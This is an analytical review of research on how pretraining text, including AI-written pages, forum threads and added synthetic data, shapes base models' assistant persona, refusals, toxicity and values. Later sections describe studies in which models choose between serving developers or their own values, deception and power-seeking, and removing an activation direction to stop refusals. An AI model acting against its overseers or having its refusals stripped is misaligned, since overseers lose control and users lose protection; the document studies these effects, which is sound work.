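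For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used crawls up to the end of 2024. If we work back from the growth rate, about 11% of pages at that time would have contained AI text. The share across all 104 crawls was presumably lower, because many of them predate ChatGPT.

Filtering may have raised the share of AI-written text again. According to *Olmo 3*, the classifier that scored web pages for quality was trained on good examples that included two large collections of chatbot dialogues, UltraChat and WildChat, along with ELI5, a set of explanations from Reddit. The developers then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. This classifier would probably favour AI-written explanations and human ones in a similar style. Running an AI detector on the pages before and after filtering would show how large the effect was.

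### Models that claim another company's name

A model trained on chatbot transcripts might also give the chatbot's name as its own. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this self-identification confusion. *STEMMA* (2026) describes an adversarial test of how models identify themselves. When models named the wrong developer, it was usually Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

The result is striking, but both studies concern language models in general. A finished assistant may have picked up the wrong name in post-training, if its developers fine-tuned it on another chatbot's replies. A base model that called itself ChatGPT would be better evidence that models learn from AI-written chats on the web. It still wouldn't be proof, because news articles alone could make "ChatGPT" the most likely name for an AI assistant, even if the corpus contained no transcripts.

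A small number of transcripts could still have a large influence, because few other documents look like them. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is a chatbot transcript and that 90% of transcripts label the turns "User" and "Assistant", while one in 100,000 other documents does so. The chance that a document with these labels is a transcript is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.99.$$

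The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why forum data influences how a base model continues prompts that contain usernames and posting times. A base model could therefore sound like ChatGPT after an "Assistant" label and like a Redditor under a thread title, and its behaviour in one format would be weak evidence of its behaviour in the other.

### What Olmo 3's developers added on purpose

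The 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first training phase include no separate collection of instructions or chats. The developers kept such material for later because there was too little of it to matter at that scale and because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results. The 100 billion tokens of midtraining do include it.

| Type of text | Share of midtraining | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
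| Web pages | 27.4% | High-scoring pages from the earlier crawl and a separate science-heavy crawl |
| Code | 20.0% | Half from GitHub, half rewritten Python |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | Synthetic problems, solutions and conversations about them |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Reddit To Flashcards, questions about Wikipedia passages and a set from Nvidia's Nemotron data |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Step-by-step reasoning, much of it by other AI models |
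| Instructions | 6.1% | Flan (5.0%) and Tülu 3 fine-tuning data (1.1%) |
| Academic papers | 5.0% | Text from PDFs |

The developers label nearly 58% of this mixture as synthetic. Not all of that is AI prose, since Flan puts existing benchmark questions into templates. But the Tülu 3 data was made for fine-tuning an assistant, so Olmo 3's base model was trained on an assistant's replies before post-training began. Adding instructions at this stage predates Olmo 3, as *OLMo-Detect* reports 17 billion tokens of Flan in the collection for OLMo 2's midtraining.

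Instructions and reasoning traces made up only about 0.2% of the text Olmo 3 had processed by the end of midtraining. Such a small share can still matter, as a test of chat formatting shows. The developers briefly trained models on the Tülu 3 data with the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The models then kept writing the markers, and their score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the scoring software could no longer extract the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46%.

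The Allen Institute therefore removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines. This makes the chat data harder to notice from outside. Someone who prompted the base model with chat markers and got a poor reply might wrongly conclude that it had never trained on chats.

The developers also ran an ablation that compared two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens, one with instructions and reasoning traces and one without. Including this data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, and every other category improved too. They removed both kinds of data together and measured only benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the instructions made the model warmer or more likely to answer a bare question. The two models would be well suited to testing this, since they started from the same point and trained on the same number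 of tokens.

### Reddit posts rewritten as flashcards

GPT-4o-mini wrote the text in Reddit To Flashcards, though the name suggests forum data. The developers chose subreddits on academic subjects and had the model turn each post and a comment on it into multiple-choice questions, in seven formats. The midtraining sample contains 101 million of these items, averaging about 58 tokens each.

In an invented example, a user asks why his bread has a dense layer at the bottom. Someone replies that the loaf needs longer in the oven, and that he made the same mistake for a year before his wife bought him a thermometer. A flashcard made from this exchange lists "underbaking" as one of four options for the most likely cause of a dense layer in bread. It keeps the fact but leaves out the personal story and no longer shows one person talking to another.

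In a short training run of 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with flashcards raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 55.6% to 58.8%. Scores on tasks where the model writes its own answer fell slightly, from 53.4% to 52.5%, so the flashcards seem to have improved its handling of multiple-choice questions in particular. If they also affected its persona, they probably moved it closer to the style of an exam paper than to that of Reddit.

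### Qwen2.5 and the missing template

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also reports that Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare question and often gave better answers without a template. The table gives the average score, in per cent, of two mathematical versions of the models across five sets of competition and exam problems.

| Text around the question | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
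|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Conversation template from DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| None | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Both models scored at least 60% higher when given only the question than when given worked examples, the traditional way to prompt a base model. The pattern didn't hold on one difficult competition, where the larger model scored 16.7% with Qwen's template and almost nothing without it.

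The researchers' hypothesis is that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to answers. The developers had disclosed that pretraining for the mathematical models included question-and-answer data from a chat model. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$, the training objective splits into two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(q, o) = \log p_\theta(q) + \log p_\theta(o \mid q).$$

Supervised fine-tuning on answers also improves the second part. Pretraining on joined pairs therefore includes the same training as the first step of making an assistant, and also trains the model to write questions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the ability of Qwen2.5 base models to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. Neither paper tests this by training a Qwen model without the data.

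Homework sites also put answers directly after questions, so web text could have taught Qwen2.5 the same habit. But Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3-Base also trained on plenty of web text, and they answered bare questions less often. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, even though it came out in December 2024 and its web data could easily have included more than a year of ChatGPT-era pages. AI text from the crawl doesn't seem to be enough to make a base model answer by default, so the deliberate additions better explain Qwen's behavior. Differences in web filtering could also have contributed.

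Even the DeepSeek model showed behaviour that people associate with post-trained systems. Partway through a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking." Many models reconsider their answers, but the stage direction looks more like text from a forum or an online role-play than from an AI tutor.

### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

Base models can refuse harmful requests without any post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

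Many of the refusals by the Qwen and Gemma base models sounded just like those of a finished assistant. The base and chat versions also refused by a similar mechanism. In each model's activations, the researchers found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost completely stopped them from refusing, whether the direction came from the base or the chat version. For these models, post-training mostly strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had.

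Both models came after ChatGPT, so they could have learned their refusals from its outputs. LLaMA 1's web data ends before November 2022, so it could not have learned much from them, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model built from it, gave long moral explanations. Removing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing, so its refusal mechanism may have been different. When the researchers strengthened the direction found in the base model, the model often responded that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

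LLaMA may therefore just have been confused, with the phrase count recording its confused replies as refusals. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a confused model should also fail on harmless requests, and LLaMA's refusal rate on those was low. Kissane and colleagues also mention that another team had already found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022.

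A follow-up check in the comments used Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile. It refused 13% of the requests when the prompt contained only labels for a user and an assistant. It refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence, when the prompt also included a sentence about an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, even though that sentence didn't mention refusal. One commenter explained the general pattern by saying that a base model would expect far fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". This fits the idea that the model infers a speaker from the prompt. The jump from 13% to 100% also shows that a base model's refusal rate under one prompt can be a poor guide to its rate under another.

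The comments raise the further problem that the newer models' polished refusals could come from ChatGPT transcripts on the web, from deliberate additions to the pretraining data, or from filtering. Qwen's developers added instruction data and synthetic text to Qwen2's pretraining data, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which would leave fewer examples of people helping with harmful requests. The older models show that a base model can learn to refuse without AI-written refusals, but not which human text it learned from.

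### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by training otherwise similar models on different data. The table shows what they could conclude if a model still behaved like an assistant after each change to its training data.

| Training text | Forums included? | AI-written text included? | Conclusion if the behaviour remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text from before ChatGPT | Yes | Almost none | AI-written chats aren't needed |
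| Recent web text, without added instructions or synthetic answers | Yes | From the web only | Deliberate additions aren't needed |
| Recent web text with AI writing removed, and nothing added | Yes | Whatever the filter misses | Current human text is enough |
| Text from before the web | No | None, apart from leaks | Neither forums nor AI-written chats are needed |

#### Models with early cutoffs

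Older models provide good evidence for the first row. Anthropic's models from 2021 and the base version of Llama 2 7B both acted like assistants when the prompt included a few sample replies. Text from before ChatGPT was therefore enough for a model to learn to play an assistant quite well, but the prompt had to make the role clear.

Qwen2.5 models answer without that help. AI-written data most likely makes the assistant a base model's default speaker, while older human text could already supply most of the skill. The models also differ in age and training methods, and newer models are generally better at following a prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI-written data. It also doesn't show how much of the human text's contribution came from forums such as Stack Exchange.

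#### Removing AI text

Filtering AI text out of a recent corpus is harder than it sounds. Take a corpus in which 24% of the pages contain AI text, and a detector that catches 72.5% of them and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others. Deleting every flagged page would still leave

$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.275}{0.24 \times 0.275 + 0.76 \times 0.955} \approx 8\%.$$

The detector's mistakes could also bias the experiment. If it flags careful, polite human explanations because they resemble a chatbot's, deleting them removes human text that the model might have learned to be helpful from. If the model then turns out less helpful, that would look like evidence that AI text mattered, even though the missing human text could be the reason.

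Choosing text by date can keep AI-written chats out of the training data. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus of about 600 billion tokens, limited where possible to text from December 2022 or earlier. It includes Reddit posts and comments as well as news, fiction and scientific papers. The paper uses the corpus to check whether phrases had appeared in earlier writing, not to train a model, but its size shows that a training experiment would be practical. Researchers could train one model on such a corpus and another on the same corpus with a small share replaced by chatbot transcripts. Any difference in how the two models answered a bare question would come from the transcripts or from the text they replaced.

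### A model trained on text from before 1931

The most drastic test excludes the web altogether. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on FineWeb. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. The pre-1931 model knew less, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

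There is also a version of talkie that can hold a conversation, which might seem to settle whether a model needs forums or AI chats. It doesn't, because of how the team made it:

1. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books into pairs of instructions and responses, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. They gave the model synthetic tasks, such as summarising a document or continuing a conversation, and trained it to prefer the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated more highly. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
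3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold synthetic conversations with talkie, selected the better ones and fine-tuned the model on those.

The first step uses only old material, which shows that useful instruction data existed long before Stack Exchange. But talkie's rating of 2.0 at the start of the second step suggests that the manuals had not made it a very capable assistant, and its later improvement relied on a modern assistant. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this influence. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after the second step, a habit it probably did not learn from Edwardian etiquette books.

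The pre-1931 corpus also contains some later text. The smaller model trained on it had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team's filter for anachronisms had missed some later documents, or old ones with modern introductions or footnotes. This small amount of later text is unlikely to have taught the model to chat, but it shows how hard it is to keep such text out of even a corpus with a strict cutoff date.

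The base version would be more informative than the conversational one. It can pick up a task from examples. After being shown some Python programs, it wrote a few very simple ones, even though Python was invented decades after its training text ends. Researchers could give it and its modern twin the same short sample conversations, written in period English, and compare how well each keeps to its own turn, answers the question and stays polite. If talkie did nearly as well, novels, letters and household manuals would be enough to explain a good part of the assistant-like behavior. If it did much worse, that would suggest that something in modern web text matters. FineWeb contains both forum pages and AI-written ones, so comparing the twins alone couldn't show which was responsible.

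## Experiments that change the share of forum text

To find out what forum text does to a base model, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes forum text, then compare them before and after identical post-training. No published study appears to have done this to measure conversational persona. Some of the nearest experiments change the forum text but measure other outcomes. The rest measure character but change a different kind of text.

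### Two models that differ only in forum text

Taking forum text out of a corpus leaves a gap, and something has to fill it if both models are to train for equally long. Suppose forum text $F$ has a mixture weight of $w$, the rest of the corpus is $R$, and the substitute is $S$. The two training mixtures are

$$wF + (1-w)R \qquad \text{and} \qquad wS + (1-w)R.$$

If $m$ is a score for some trait, such as how often a model's replies insult the user, the effect of the forum text is

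$$\Delta = \overline{m}_{F} - \overline{m}_{S},$$

where each bar is an average over several training runs with different random seeds. Two models trained on identical data also differ a little by chance, so a single pair of runs can mislead.

$\Delta$ depends as much on the text that replaces the forum text as on the forum text itself. A model might seem chatty only because the model it is compared with was trained on more encyclopedia text. Testing several replacements would therefore be more useful than testing one.

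| What replaces the threads | What a difference in persona would reflect |
|---|---|
| Other web text chosen at random | Forums as a whole, including their subjects |
| Articles on the same subjects | The way people write on forums |
| The same comments as separate documents | Comments appearing as replies to each other |
| The same threads, reworded in a neutral tone | The jokes, insults and warmth |

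Dolma's comparison of thread formats resembles the experiment in the third row, but measured only benchmark accuracy. The experiment in the fourth row would need a language model to reword the threads, and that model could add some of its own style. As a control, researchers could have the same model reword the original threads without changing their tone.

A developer who deletes a Reddit archive from the corpus will still train on forum pages from Common Crawl unless they remove those too. Both versions of the corpus should leave out AI-written chats, and neither should use a quality filter based on Reddit votes.

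Researchers would then give both base models the same requests in several formats, including a bare question, a forum thread and a conversation with an assistant. If forum text affects only how a model writes in forums, the two models should differ in the thread format and hardly at all in the others. Researchers would also need to test each model's knowledge, because a model that understands less will usually seem less helpful.

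After identical post-training, the same measurements would show how much of the difference remains:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{post}}}{\Delta_{\text{base}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that post-training left the difference unchanged, and 0 means that it removed the difference. A negative value means that the model with more of the trait as a base model had less of it as an assistant. Something similar has happened in two experiments.

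### What continued pretraining can replace

Such a test is rare partly because of its cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the design, though it varied writing about AI, not forum text. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the runs with different seeds. Testing the original mixture and four substitutes with three seeds each would require 15 such runs, or about 300,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $600,000 for models well behind the frontier.

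Continued pretraining takes much less compute. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, training one of these models on another billion tokens would take about 36 hours. Researchers can therefore try dozens of corpora, starting from the same model each time, which is a good way to find out whether a kind of text can change a persona at all.

Continued pretraining can add forum text but can't remove what was in the original training data. A model such as Llama 3 has already trained on a great many web pages, so more forum text may change little even if the first few billion tokens of it mattered a lot. The added text also comes last, so no later text dilutes it, and it may have a larger effect than if it were spread through pretraining. The first problem makes the estimate too small, the second makes it too large, and the result alone doesn't show which is worse.

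Further training can change a model whatever the text, so the experiment needs a control version trained for equally long on ordinary mixed text. Without one, researchers could easily mistake the general effects of further training for effects of the forum text.

### Taking text out of the Pile, and putting 4chan in

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the age, filtering or sources of the text. Nine of the models used the Pile with one group of sources left out.

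None of the groups corresponds to forums. The "social" group combined Hacker News and Ubuntu IRC with subtitles, Enron emails and European Parliament proceedings. Stack Exchange was in another group, with GitHub code and mathematical problems. The table shows some of the results. The toxicity columns give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Group left out | Share of the text | Change in question-answering score | Toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Toxic continuation, toxic prompts |
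|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 45.4% | 88.9% |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | 47.2% | 85.4% |
| Code, mathematics and Stack Exchange | 19.1% | −0.1 | 46.5% | 87.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | 49.4% | 89.0% |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | 43.5% | 87.4% |
| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | −1.4 | 42.1% | 88.0% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | 46.2% | 87.8% |

Leaving out the social group made the model slightly more toxic after harmless prompts and slightly less toxic after toxic ones. These differences could easily be chance, because only 1.2% of the text was removed and each version was trained only once. Scores on some types of question changed more than the question-answering average, falling by 3.7 on questions based on web text and rising by 3.5 on academic ones. But scores on web questions fell by at least 2.5 whichever group the researchers left out, so the complete model may have scored unusually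 high on those questions by chance.

Toxicity after harmless prompts fell most when the researchers left out OpenWebText2, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. Reddit's links may therefore have influenced toxicity more than the chat logs and comments in the social group did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because OpenWebText2 was almost six times as large as the social group. The test prompts also came from a very similar collection of pages, and a model trained without such pages might continue them differently for that reason alone.

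Longpre and colleagues measured capability and toxicity, which are only a small part of persona. They fine-tuned each model on a set of questions and answers before testing its knowledge, so the scores can't show whether one base model was more likely to answer a question before fine-tuning. Leaving out a whole source also removes both its subjects and its style, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

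*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the share of the pretraining corpus taken from 4chan, a site of anonymous message boards known for abuse, from 0% to 20%. The models wrote more toxic text as the share rose.

The researchers then tried to reduce the models' toxicity with inference-time intervention, a form of steering that shifts a model's activations while it generates text. With steering, toxicity instead fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Above 10%, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text. A prompt designed to reduce toxicity also worked better on the model trained with 10% 4chan text than on the one trained without it.

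A likely explanation is that a model needs examples of toxic text to represent toxicity clearly, and that researchers can suppress a clear representation without disturbing much else. The filtering experiments by Longpre and colleagues fit this explanation. Their models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on a corpus with the *least* toxic documents removed.

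The 4chan result complicates the usual argument for cleaning forum data, because the rudest base model may not become the rudest finished product. But the researchers link the 10% figure to their relatively small models and corpora, and 10% is a very large share for one abusive site. They measured toxicity, not persona more broadly. The design also doesn't separate the effects of 4chan's subjects from those of its manner, or show that the text had to come from a forum, since novels full of abuse might have worked just as well. Steering and prompting don't change a model's parameters, so the same benefit might not appear after fine-tuning.

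### Opinions after training on partisan Reddit

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, measured a different part of persona, a model's political opinions. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of about the same size. Three came from Reddit and three from news sites, and each set had one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist corpus.

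The researchers tested the models on 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. RoBERTa fills gaps in text instead of writing replies, so they had it complete the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response, and another model judged whether it agreed with the statement.

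The models generally moved toward the political leaning of their new training text. Left-leaning Reddit text had a particularly large effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were small.

| Source of the added text | Average change in RoBERTa's social score | Average change in its economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

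Crossing political leaning with source was a good choice because left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits share a format and much of their slang, so training on Reddit as such can't explain the difference between those two models. Comparing Reddit with news is harder because the two also cover different subjects. Feng and colleagues suspect that Reddit moved the social score more because its users argue more about cultural issues, while newspapers report more on the economy. If so, subject matter explains the result at least as well as forum style does. The centrist Reddit corpus came from subreddits that aren't about politics, so it also differed from the others in subject.

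The researchers also removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, which took out much of the hostility that people associate with political forums. The remaining posts could change which opinions a model agreed with, but the test doesn't show whether the model became ruder, warmer or more inclined to argue with a user.

Feng and colleagues tried to produce more extreme models by using more data and more passes over it, but the scores didn't approach either end of the scale. This fits the worry that continued pretraining has to work against everything a model learned before. The models are old, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to current ones.

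### Personality scores and the features of each corpus

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) tried to explain models' personalities by the language of their training text. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B separately on 11 corpora made from parts of the Pile. Each corpus had about 68.6 million tokens, so differences in the amount of text can't explain the results. They then gave each model a 1,000-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, scored from 1 to 5.

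Three of the corpora included forum text, always mixed with something else.

| Added training text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original Llama 3) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Stack Exchange and GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Hacker News and GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Stack Exchange, Hacker News and Enron emails | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
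| US court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Classic books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |

The model became less extraverted and less agreeable after further training on Stack Exchange and GitHub. But extraversion fell after training on all 11 corpora, and court opinions lowered agreeableness slightly more than Stack Exchange and GitHub did. Some of the change probably came from the further training itself. Wang and colleagues did not train a control version on ordinary mixed text, so we don't know how much.

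The differences in agreeableness may also be noise. If the 1,000 items are divided evenly among the five traits, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly 0.13. The fall in agreeableness from 3.07 to 2.88 is then about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The fall in extraversion from 3.33 to 2.91 is larger, at more than three standard errors.

Wang and colleagues measured five features of each corpus and expected each to influence a particular trait. They argue, for example, that a model trained on text full of commands will be more assertive and therefore more extraverted. Their tables don't support their claim to have established a causal link between such features and personality. The last column below is calculated from the published scores of the 11 retrained models.

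| Feature of the corpus | Trait it should affect | Expected direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | Up | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Up | −0.13 |
| Average sentence length | Conscientiousness | Up | +0.34 |
| Swings between positive and negative sentences | Neuroticism | Up | −0.32 |
| Impersonal pronouns over personal ones | Agreeableness | Down | −0.09 |

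With 11 corpora, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.6 to be statistically significant. None of these five comes close, and three have the wrong sign.

The paper's own explanations rely more on combinations of features. Text from Stack Exchange and GitHub uses "I" and "you" a lot, which should make a model more agreeable. Wang and colleagues suggest that it didn't because the tone of such text swings between frustration and relief. This is a reasonable description of people debugging code, but the corpus of Stack Exchange, Hacker News and Enron emails has almost the same pronoun score and nearly as much variation in tone, and the model trained on it kept its agreeableness. With only 11 models, some combination of the five features will fit almost any result.

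Subject and style also changed together in every corpus. To separate their effects, researchers could rewrite the same Stack Exchange answers with more commands or fewer personal pronouns and train a model on each version. They would also need to examine the models' actual replies, because a model's rating of a statement about being talkative isn't good evidence of how talkative its replies are.

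The study measured capability as well as personality. The model trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub was one of the best of the retrained models, but it still scored below the original Llama 3 in 12 of 14 subject categories on two multiple-choice exams. Because the paper is about the benefits of suppressing personality, it should probably give more attention to the original model.

### Popular posts as poor training text

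*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that language models became less capable after continued pretraining on junk posts from Twitter/X. Xing and colleagues used two definitions of junk, one based on engagement (short, popular posts) and the other on content (sensationalist posts). They conclude that continued exposure to such text causes a "systematic cognitive decline".

The two definitions partly separate how a post spreads from what it contains, which few studies of forum data attempt. They don't separate topic from style, since a sensationalist post usually differs from a sober one in both. The conclusion is about capability, so it doesn't establish how the same posts affect a model's conversational manner.

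Some developers use votes as a sign of quality. Dolma's rules, for example, dropped Reddit comments that were short or unpopular. The Twitter/X findings support dropping short comments but give some reason to doubt dropping unpopular ones, though popularity on Twitter/X may not mean the same thing as votes on a forum.

### Adding 1% of writing about AI

None of these experiments shows very convincingly that pretraining text can change a model's character. Tice and colleagues do show it, with text that describes how AI systems behave. They trained four versions of the same model on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion of midtraining:

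- One version used the text as it was.
- For another, they removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, and filled the gap by repeating some of the rest.
- Two others had the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. In one case the documents described AI systems behaving badly, in the other behaving well.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The researchers then gave the base models 4,174 questions, each asking them to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one, an assistant designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the assistant's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest as a check.

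| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Without writing about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Memorised answers can't easily explain the drop from 40% to 6% on the held-back questions. The models shared an architecture and most of their other training text, so the added documents are by far the most likely cause. Each version was trained only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

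Adding text about badly behaved AI had much less effect, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained plenty of it. Similarly, if a base model has already trained on millions of forum quarrels, another million may not change it much, and a researcher who only adds text would wrongly conclude that quarrels don't matter.

The experiment varied what the text said about AI, not whether it came from forums. Some of the documents that Tice and colleagues removed were presumably forum threads, but the results don't separate the effect of these from that of novels or research papers. Most forum threads are about people, so any influence on the Assistant would be less direct. The experiments with human characters in *Story Imprinting* suggest that such influence is possible. The test that Tice and colleagues used is also narrow, since the model chooses between two written options instead of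 holding a conversation. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks, measured after post-training, were 2 to 4 percentage points lower when documents about well-behaved AI were added.

Tice and colleagues also tested when to add the synthetic documents. In some versions they added them only in midtraining, or only in one billion tokens of continued pretraining at the end. The base models changed more when the documents came later, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as many documents. This is direct evidence that continued pretraining can exaggerate a text's effect compared with mixing it in throughout.

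### What outlasts post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They then tested them with a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained on the unchanged text made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one with well-behaved AI added did so 9% of the time. The gap had been 36 points between the base models and was now 25, so

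$$\rho \approx \frac{25}{36} \approx 0.7.$$

This is only approximate, because the base models had a simpler prompt. But a large part of the difference survived.

The model trained on examples of badly behaved AI made more bad choices than the unchanged version as a base model, but fewer after post-training. This negative $\rho$ resembles the 4chan result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, when they added the same kind of documents only late in training, the extra bad behaviour survived post-training. A test of forum hostility could therefore produce opposite results depending on whether researchers mixed the threads in from the start or added them at the end.

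The post-training may also have left these traits unchanged because it mostly targeted other behavior. Its safety examples covered toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test measured deception and power-seeking. Developers put much more effort into making an assistant polite, so a rude manner learned from forums would probably be less likely to survive. Habits that nobody thinks to train away are more likely to remain, such as claiming personal experience, as LIMA did when it wrote that it had quietened dogs with Benadryl.

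Pretraining text also has a small lasting effect on models fine-tuned for a single task. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text from different years, then fine-tuned them on tasks that depend on the date, such as identifying the source of a news article. A one-year mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even when the fine-tuning data came from the right year. A mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered scores by 2.8 points, so the later training mattered much more. The effect of pretraining was close to zero in a model with 20 million parameters, which suggests that pretraining text has a more lasting effect on larger models.

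The partisan RoBERTa models also kept some of their leanings after Feng and colleagues fine-tuned them on identical data to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning model scored 85.1 and the right-leaning model scored 86.9. These gaps are small, but they show that training on political text can affect how a model classifies posts after fine-tuning, even when it isn't prompted for political opinions.

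Pretraining can even affect how replies are scored in post-training. Developers usually build the reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Those built from Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as ambition and competence, while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning warmth and connection with others.

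The difference remained when the reward models were fine-tuned the same way on the same preference data, and the researchers traced it to the probabilities of the pretrained models. It also persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. If forum text does shape a base model's values, some of that influence could reach an assistant through its reward model, even if the assistant was built on a different base model. But Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training as well as data, so the comparison can't show whether forum text caused either preference.

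Persona directions from early in Olmo 3's pretraining also worked after its post-training, though some had weakened. These results suggest that pretraining has lasting effects, but they don't show that a finished assistant sounds like its pretraining data.

*Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025) gives an example of a forum's tone disappearing. The researchers compared human replies to 15,206 posts about individual companies on r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit where amateur investors discuss shares, with replies from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. To score each reply, they had a language model estimate the chance that the share price would rise, once from the post alone and once from the post and reply together.

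When the base model scored the replies, its own were on average 0.02 more optimistic than the human ones. The tuned model's replies were 0.11 more optimistic. With the most random sampling, the base model's replies were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones, while the tuned model's gap was 0.12. Post-training had moved the model away from the forum's average level of optimism.

Flattery alone doesn't explain this, because the tuned model was also more optimistic than human users when the original post predicted a fall in the share price. A model that simply agreed with the post would have been more pessimistic. Telling the tuned model to respond as a professional investor reduced the gap by about 14%, with the tuned model as scorer.

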